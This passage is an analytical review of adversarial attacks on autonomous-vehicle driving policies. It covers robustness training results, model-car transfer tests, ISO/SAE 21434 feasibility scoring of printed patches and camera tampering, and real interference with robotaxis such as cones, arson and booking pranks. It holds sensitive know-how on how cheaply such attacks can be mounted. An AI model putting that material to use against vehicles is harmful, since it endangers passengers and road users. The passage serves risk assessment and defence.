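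IGCARL and CARRL both reduce collisions greatly compared with PPO. Their gains over the better methods are smaller and depend on how they are measured. Fan and colleagues report that IGCARL's success rates are at least 27.9% higher than DARRL's in relative terms at the two larger values of ε, which amounts to differences of 17 and 19 percentage points. At ε = 0.01, IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL, and ordinary SAC, which has no protection against attacks, did better than both, with collisions in only 0.6% of runs. CARRL's headline gain of 22.66% is in percentage points and comes from the largest attack, where the next best method, a version of SAC with a safety constraint, crashed in 61.3% of runs.

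One result suggests that the IGCARL tests missed stronger attacks. An adversary allowed to change each number by up to 0.05 can still make any change of 0.03 or less, so raising the limit can't weaken the strongest attack. Yet when the limit rose from 0.03 to 0.05, IGCARL's collision rate fell from 25.5% to 12.8%, and DARRL's fell too. If the same trained drivers were tested at both limits, IGCARL's true worst-case collision rate at 0.05 is at least 25.5%. A more convincing test would freeze the finished policy and train several new adversaries against it. Gleave and colleagues did this with their retrained simulated runner, and a new adversary still beat it.

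DARRL's crash rate without an attack also differed greatly between the two studies, at 1.5% of runs in one and 18.3% in the other, although the teams overlap and the driving task is nearly the same. Part of the apparent gain may therefore depend on how well the researchers trained DARRL.

The extra protection made both policies drive more slowly in normal traffic. Without an attack, IGCARL averaged 12.57 metres per second, about 4% less than the fastest method in its study, and CARRL averaged 10.98, 15% less than PPO. Slower driving can prevent collisions by itself, so a fair comparison would include an ordinary policy trained to drive equally slowly. Against an adversary that could interfere at every step, CARRL had a 26.83% lower collision rate than a variant trained under constant attack, but also a 6.5% lower success rate. More of its runs must therefore have ended without a collision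 but short of the destination.

The consistency constraint may explain some of this caution. With the scaling in the earlier SUMO example, a change of 0.05 is 10 metres. A policy that has to respond almost identically to cars 10 and 20 metres away can drive safely only by treating both as if they were 10 metres away.

### From simulation to model cars

In *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019) tested whether adversarial training helps policies cope with the physical world. They trained policies with PPO in SUMO and moved them without further training to a 1:25 scale model city at the University of Delaware. Two groups of cars arrived at a roundabout from different directions. An RL policy controlled the speed of the first car in each group, and conventional software drove the others.

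Some policies trained with random noise and others with an adversary that altered their observations, their actions or both. The adversary's reward was the negative of the policy's, which depended mainly on keeping traffic moving. In the physical tests, the researchers varied the size of each group and delayed its start by up to 4 seconds, but they did not attack the cars. The table compares travel times with those of the conventional software alone.

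| Training | Travel time saved | Trials | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 3.5% | 32 | 0 |
| Random noise in observations | 2.6% | 18 | 0 |
| Random noise in actions | 2.4% | 37 | 0 |
| Random noise in both | −9.2% | 26 | 0 |
| Adversary alters observations | 9.6% | 26 | 10 |
| Adversary alters actions | 6.4% | 23 | 0 |
| Adversary alters both | 6.3% | 29 | 0 |

Adversarial training improved travel times after the move to physical cars, and two of the three versions didn't crash. The third had trained only against altered observations, a kind of attack that IGCARL and CARRL also train against. It was the fastest, but it accelerated so hard that its two cars collided. Resistance to an adversary in simulation therefore doesn't guarantee safe driving outside it. The newer methods do give more weight to collisions in both the driver's reward and the adversary's.

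The model-car tests also left out the hardest part of the transfer, recognising the surroundings from sensor data. A motion-capture system tracked the cars' positions from outside, and a central computer passed these to the policy. The tests show that a policy can cope with real delays and imperfect movement, but not how it would respond to printed patches or false LiDAR points.

### Patches, false points and hostile cars

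A policy that resists small changes to every input may not resist a large change to a few of them. A patch covers only part of the image, but it can turn black pixels there white. A LiDAR spoofer who hides the nearest car can also change the policy's inputs by far more than the 0.05 allowed in IGCARL's training. The policy would then have to remember that a car was there a moment ago, which a consistency constraint on single observations doesn't train it to do.

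Hostile driving is a different problem because the observation is correct. When a car really cuts in 10 metres ahead, the policy should respond strongly, and training it to ignore changes of that size could make it react too late. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* recommends changing the environment to teach a policy to recover from bad situations. For driving, that could mean training with cars that brake or swerve unexpectedly.

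Protection against one kind of attack also fails to cover combinations. According to the survey, Erdem and Üre (2025) found that agents trained against only altered observations or only altered actions remained vulnerable to an adversary that used both. They instead trained agents against an adversary that divides a shared limit on its changes between the two. A driving policy might similarly need to train with patches, missing LiDAR points and hostile cars, but each addition makes training harder and may make normal driving more cautious.

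IGCARL and CARRL have not been through any of these tests, and both have been run only in SUMO. No defence in the survey by Demontis and colleagues had been tried on a real car either. Such a trial could use a closed track and an inflatable obstacle, as the LiDAR tests with Autoware did. Researchers could run a car past the same printed patch at the same speed under an ordinary policy and a hardened one, each with the emergency brake first on and then off.

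## How attack feasibility is rated and what attackers have done

Car manufacturers can't defend against every attack that works in a simulator, so their engineers rank attacks by the harm they could cause and the effort they would take. The usual method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. It provides little information about motive, which matters for the last of the six conditions, whether an attacker would choose an adversarial attack over a simpler one. Past interference with driverless cars is better evidence of what people want to do to them and how much effort they will make.

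### Five scores for effort

ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example ways to rate the effort an attack takes, but doesn't prescribe one. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the values for the most detailed of them, which adds up points for five factors. A higher total means a harder attack.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
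| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) gives the example of an expert who needs 14 days, public information and standard equipment, and has unlimited opportunity. The time adds 4 points, the expertise 6 and the other factors 0, so the total is 10 and the feasibility is high.

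Engineers then combine feasibility with impact, which ranges from negligible to severe, to get a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, an attack with severe impact, such as a fatal crash, has a risk value of 2 if its feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high.

The points are less exact than they look. The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, an older standard for evaluating computer security. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), that standard gives 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, where the newer method gives 17. An attack that takes an expert five months, with public knowledge, standard equipment and an easy opportunity, is rated medium feasibility (17 points in total) with the older value and low (24) with the newer one.

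### Rating a printed patch and an altered camera image

The table applies the car standard's points to two attacks, a printed patch beside the road and altered camera data inside the car. The levels are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patch against openpilot | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
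| New patch against secret software | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| Copy of a published patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Altered images, device fitted to the victim's car | 17 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 46 | Very low |
| Altered images, published remote intrusion | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | High |

openpilot's weights are public, so knowledge of the target costs the attacker nothing. An expert might need up to a month to compute and test a pattern. The window is easy because anyone can reach a roadside, and a computer and a large printer are standard equipment.

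If the software is secret, the attacker has to train a surrogate model and try patterns on a real car, which could take six months. The total of 24 is for an attacker who already owns a suitable car. If an analyst counts buying one as specialised equipment, that adds 4 points and lowers the feasibility rating from low to very low.

Once someone publishes a working pattern, anyone can print it, and the risk rating for a fatal crash rises from 3 to 5 even though the car hasn't changed. Breier and Hou found the same jump for attacks on a car's electronics. The first attacker may need months, but later attackers need only the published procedure and the same equipment. Evaluators of smart cards rate the discovery of an attack separately from its later use, but ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't separate the two.

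The rating for a device in the victim's car depends much less on judgement. The attacker needs experts in electronics and machine learning, confidential details of the camera connection, and enough time alone with the car to fit the device. Even if the work took only a month and the window of opportunity were rated moderate, the attack would still score 27 points. A published remote intrusion changes the rating completely if it gives access to the camera images and the carmaker hasn't fixed the flaw.

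*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) rates a related attack, in which someone alters data on one of a car's internal channels. An attacker who learns how the data behave by recording ordinary traffic needs a week, proficient skills, public knowledge, a moderate window and a laptop, for a total of 8 points, or high feasibility. An attacker who relies on the system's design data needs up to a month, expert skills, confidential knowledge, and the same window and equipment, for a total of 21 points, or low feasibility. However, both attackers must already be able to write to the channel. The moderate window covers this access and adds only 4 points to the first rating, although getting into the car may be the hardest part.

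The feasibility rating also depends on how analysts combine the steps of an attack. For example, an intrusion might score 4 points for time, 8 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 4 for window of opportunity and 4 for equipment, a total of 23. The computation that follows might score 4, 6, 7, 0 and 0, a total of 17. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) rates a whole attack by its hardest step, which gives 23, or low feasibility. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* instead takes the highest level of expertise that any step needs. Doing the same for every factor gives 4 + 8 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 27, or very low feasibility. Neither rule adds the steps' times together, although one person doing two one-month steps in turn would need two months.

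*Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) rates published attacks on cameras and their software. Attacks with printed images, stickers and solid objects in the scene received risk values of 1 to 3 out of 5, mainly because they needed knowledge of the model or special equipment. An attack on the connection between the camera and the computer received 1. Five attacks with lasers, projectors or other light sources received 4 or 5, and none needed knowledge of the system. But the ratings leave out elapsed time, which can contribute more points than any other factor. They also measure the window of opportunity by the attacker's distance from the car.

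None of the five factors measures how likely an attack is to work. Stickers on traffic signs fooled production cars in 2 of 30 combinations, and an analyst can account for that low success rate only indirectly, for instance by assuming that a reliable version would take longer to develop. Breier and Hou cite a study of machine-learning models in automated driving that concluded an attacker's effort can't be expressed as a single value.

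The standard's two other methods are simpler but handle these cases badly. One rates feasibility only by how the attacker reaches the target, so a network attack rates high and anything that needs physical access rates very low. A patch beside the road acts on the car from a distance, so it is unclear which category applies. The other method multiplies four scores from a common system for rating software flaws. Breier and Hou calculate that a physical attack can score at most 0.91 under this method, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods would therefore rate the device on the camera cable very low, even if it took only thirty seconds to fit.

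### What vehicle rules require

UN Regulation 155 makes a cybersecurity risk assessment compulsory in the countries that apply it. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a manufacturer needs a security management certificate, valid for up to three years, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. That approval depends on a risk assessment, protection proportionate to the risks, testing, and the ability to detect and respond to attacks.

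The regulation's text in the *Official Journal of the European Union* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that one or more threats can exploit. A driving policy's tendency to follow a printed pattern into the oncoming lane fits this definition, so a manufacturer that knows of it has good reason to include it in the assessment. But the regulation does not require learned driving models to pass a specific test against these patterns. A manufacturer that rates the feasibility of an attack with such a pattern as very low can defend doing little about it, and that rating may depend on whether an analyst counts a test car as special equipment.

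Annex 5 of UN Regulation 155 lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including the theft of cryptographic keys and tampering with hardware. A UN workshop concluded that the annex should not become a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted a supplement in 2023 with better explanations and examples of spoofing threats. The United States doesn't apply Regulation 155, so Waymo's taxis in American cities don't need approval under it.

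ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, design errors or hardware faults in the AI, and leaves deliberate attacks mainly to ISO/SAE 21434. The two overlap where natural conditions or an attacker could trigger the same failure. If worn road markings can make a policy leave its lane, engineers have to treat that as a safety problem even if they think no one would paint false markings.

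### Cones, fires and unwanted taxis

The best-known cases of interference with driverless cars needed almost no technical skill. In 2018 the Arizona Republic reported at least 21 incidents over two years involving Waymo's test vans in Chandler, Arizona. People threw stones, slashed a tyre and, in one case, pointed a gun at the safety driver. The incident that most resembles the hostile driving in RL experiments involved a Jeep driver who repeatedly forced vans off the road, without needing a trained adversarial policy.

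In July 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet would stop a Waymo or Cruise car until someone removed it. They were protesting against the expansion of robotaxi services and encouraged others to use cones too. Other people have blocked the cars by standing in front of them. In September 2024, two men did this to a Waymo in San Francisco and asked the woman inside for her phone number, and the car stayed where it was.

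Vandals have done far more damage. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and set it on fire with a firework. San Francisco prosecutors charged one person with slashing the tyres of 17 Waymo cars over three days in June 2024. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned at least five Waymo cars, and the company suspended its service in part of the city.

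An attacker can also misuse the booking system. In 2025 the programmer Riley Walz described a prank in which about 50 people ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at once, without intending to ride. Waymo stopped offering rides in the surrounding blocks until the next morning. The cars drove correctly, and the prank needed only phones and a small fee for each missed ride.

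The known cases of interference with satellite positioning are less direct. In 2013 the US communications regulator proposed a fine of almost $32,000 for a man who had installed a jammer in his truck to hide his movements from his employer. The jammer had disrupted a landing system at Newark airport. A driverless car near such a truck could lose its satellite position even though nobody meant to attack it. In a 2019 test, the security company Regulus Cyber spoofed the position of a Tesla Model 3, which then slowed down and left the highway too early.

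None of these incidents involved a computed attack on a driving model. For *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) looked for real attacks on all kinds of machine learning, starting with a public collection run by the research organisation MITRE and adding well-known papers on attacks described as practical. None of the eight cases they discuss concerns driving, and several are academic demonstrations. In the most damaging crime among them, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million.

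### What the absence of reports can show

A computed attack would be hard to recognise after a crash, because investigators may mistake the pattern for graffiti or blame the car's software. If an investigation had a 10% chance of recognising each attack, the chance of missing all ten out of ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance of missing all 50 out of 50 would be about 0.5%. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent attacks but weak evidence against a few having occurred.

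Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but these reports would also miss attacks that didn't cause a crash, such as one that made a car briefly leave its lane or stop beside a strange pattern. The past is also a limited guide because few RL-trained cars were on the road until recently.

Other fields have the same difficulty. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined web pages that had confused a company's phishing detector and found no evidence that anyone had used gradients. In a later poster, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients but that nobody can prove it yet. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks on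 network intrusion detectors. Those detectors process enormous numbers of attacks, so the lack of evidence means more for them than it does for cars.

### Why attackers may not compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers, like defenders, choose methods by how much work, money and risk they involve. The purpose of a defence is to make an attack not worth attempting, either by requiring more work or by making the consequences of failure, such as getting caught, more serious. Criminals who can get past a system with a simple trick have no reason to put more effort or money into a better one.

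They also point out that attackers face a complete system, and the model is only one part of it. An attacker may not know whether a model processed their input, or whether its output caused what they saw. Facebook's spam defence has four layers, and most attacks fail before reaching the deep-learning models in the last one. A driving policy is easier to observe because the car's movement is visible, but an attacker who sees a car ignore a patch still can't tell whether the policy, a map or a safety rule was responsible.

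The attack itself may need little computation. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, says the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common. For a driving attack, the corresponding work would include making a surrogate model, allowing for weather and viewing angles, and testing on a car. Papers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries to the target, which can be misleading because the attacker may spend many hours thinking between queries. In a phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit its solutions.

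The recorded incidents fit this argument well. The activists wanted to stop cars and draw attention, and a cone did both. A computed pattern meant to stop cars would have taken far longer to make, might not have worked, and would have looked less striking on video. People who burn cars to express anger have even less use for a subtle pattern. The argument is weaker for someone who wants to cause a crash without being blamed, since a cone doesn't make a car cross into oncoming traffic.

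If attacks are rare, cost should influence the defender's choice too. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with one hardened against attacks. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of its decisions that an attacker interferes with, and z the accuracy lost by hardening. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that attacks don't affect the hardened one, and that all errors cost the same. Hardening then pays for itself only if

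z < p × A

If an unhardened model is 95% accurate and 1% of decisions are under attack, a hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to do more good than harm. If someone attacks one car trip in a million, a hardened driving policy does more harm than good once it causes more than about one extra crash per million ordinary trips. Simulator studies with a few hundred runs can't detect such a small difference.

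### When a computed attack could be worth the effort

An adversarial attack compares better with placing a cone if one discovery works against a whole fleet. But someone still has to put up each copy of a printed pattern, so it saves less effort than a software flaw that an attacker can exploit remotely. The pattern's main advantage over a cone or a box is that people may leave it in place for weeks.

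Equal harm is also a poor assumption for a fleet attack. If a hundred cars with the same software crashed on one day, the company would probably have to stop the whole service, and the total harm would be much greater than from a hundred unrelated crashes. Raff and colleagues accept that hardening can be worthwhile if an error caused by an attacker does far more harm than an ordinary one. With p at one in a million, preventing attack-induced crashes that each do 1,000 times as much harm would justify roughly 1,000 extra ordinary crashes per million trips by this calculation. No company would accept that many, so the formula is too simple to set a safety target.

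Retraining a model can also limit how long a reusable attack works. Raff and colleagues suggest doing this every few months. They cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. Retraining gives less protection if the new model resembles the old one, as in the test where patterns computed on one version of the TCP driving model still misled others.

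An attack that looks like an accident would suit someone who wants to hurt a company or a passenger without starting a criminal investigation. But self-driving cars record what their cameras see, so a printed pattern would probably appear in the recording of every car it affected. Two unexplained swerves at the same place would give engineers a reason to check the recordings. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would do better to use the pattern only once, but would then lose the advantage of attacking a whole fleet.

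Governments have the resources for attacks that vandals could not carry out. Raff and colleagues consider adversarial attacks a special risk for organisations that face hostile states, because a state can pursue many methods at once and doesn't have to choose the cheapest. A state's intelligence service might buy several cars for testing and steal a driving network's weights, which would turn a difficult black-box attack into a white-box one. The ISO/SAE 21434 ratings give the same patch the same points whoever makes it, even though an intelligence service could routinely put in six months of expert work that most vandals could not manage.

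Raff and colleagues also expect that if companies fix their ordinary security problems but leave their models as they are, attackers will eventually turn to the models because they will be the easiest target left. This is less likely for cars than for software, because a company can't use a patch to stop people from using cones, bricks or sudden braking against its cars. Those methods will remain easy, so computed attacks are most likely to come from people whose aims the easy methods don't serve.

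### What would also fool a person

A crash under attack counts against automated driving only if a human driver would have done better. *Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) compares automated and human drivers, assuming a realistic attacker who has little access to the model's design and parameters, doesn't know all of its training data, can't easily alter sensor data in real time, and has to cope with changing roads, traffic and weather.

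They derived these limits from 14 published attacks, checking whether each needed the model's parameters, its output, direct control of its input, or a physical object. They excluded poisoned training data because they expect car companies to produce and check their own datasets. This expectation is optimistic, since companies also import software and train on recordings from customers' cars.

Under these limits, Marchiori and colleagues expect highly automated cars to recover from attacks faster and adapt better than cars that depend on a human driver. They also think attacks become easier as a car automates more tasks, because there is more to disrupt. They argue for both claims without having tested any people or cars. The claim about adaptation may not hold for a deployed policy, which learns nothing from an attack until the company retrains it. A person who has just been fooled by a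 false lane marking will probably look twice at the next one.

They recommend that companies keep their models secret until better defences exist, and acknowledge that this is security by obscurity. Secrecy makes computed attacks harder but does not protect against a missing sign or a hostile driver.

Some of these attacks also work on people. In 1996, three teenagers died at a junction near Tampa, Florida, when they drove into the path of a truck after someone had removed the stop sign. A robotaxi with a detailed map might still have stopped. Bright light is another example. US pilots reported more than 12,000 laser strikes in 2024, and in almost all of them the person holding the laser had nothing to gain. A dazzled human driver has no other way to see the road, but a car with LiDAR or radar could keep measuring it while its cameras were dazzled.

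Hostile driving falls between attacks that would also work on a human driver and attacks that work only on an automated one, because some cut-ins would make almost any driver crash and others would make only a flawed policy crash. Computed patterns, false LiDAR points and altered camera data work only on automated drivers, because a person either ignores them or never receives them.

A supervising driver can help only if there is time to react. In the earlier example, the roadside pattern moves the car over the line in two seconds if nothing corrects it, and a person who isn't steering may need most of that time to notice the drift and take the wheel.

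Human drivers also differ from one another more than cars running the same software do. If a false marking would fool 5% of people, about 10 of the next 200 drivers would follow it, and the other 190 might warn someone. A fleet running one policy could pass it 200 times without an error or make nearly the same error each time. Once the company finds out what went wrong, it can correct every car with one update, which nobody can do for human drivers.
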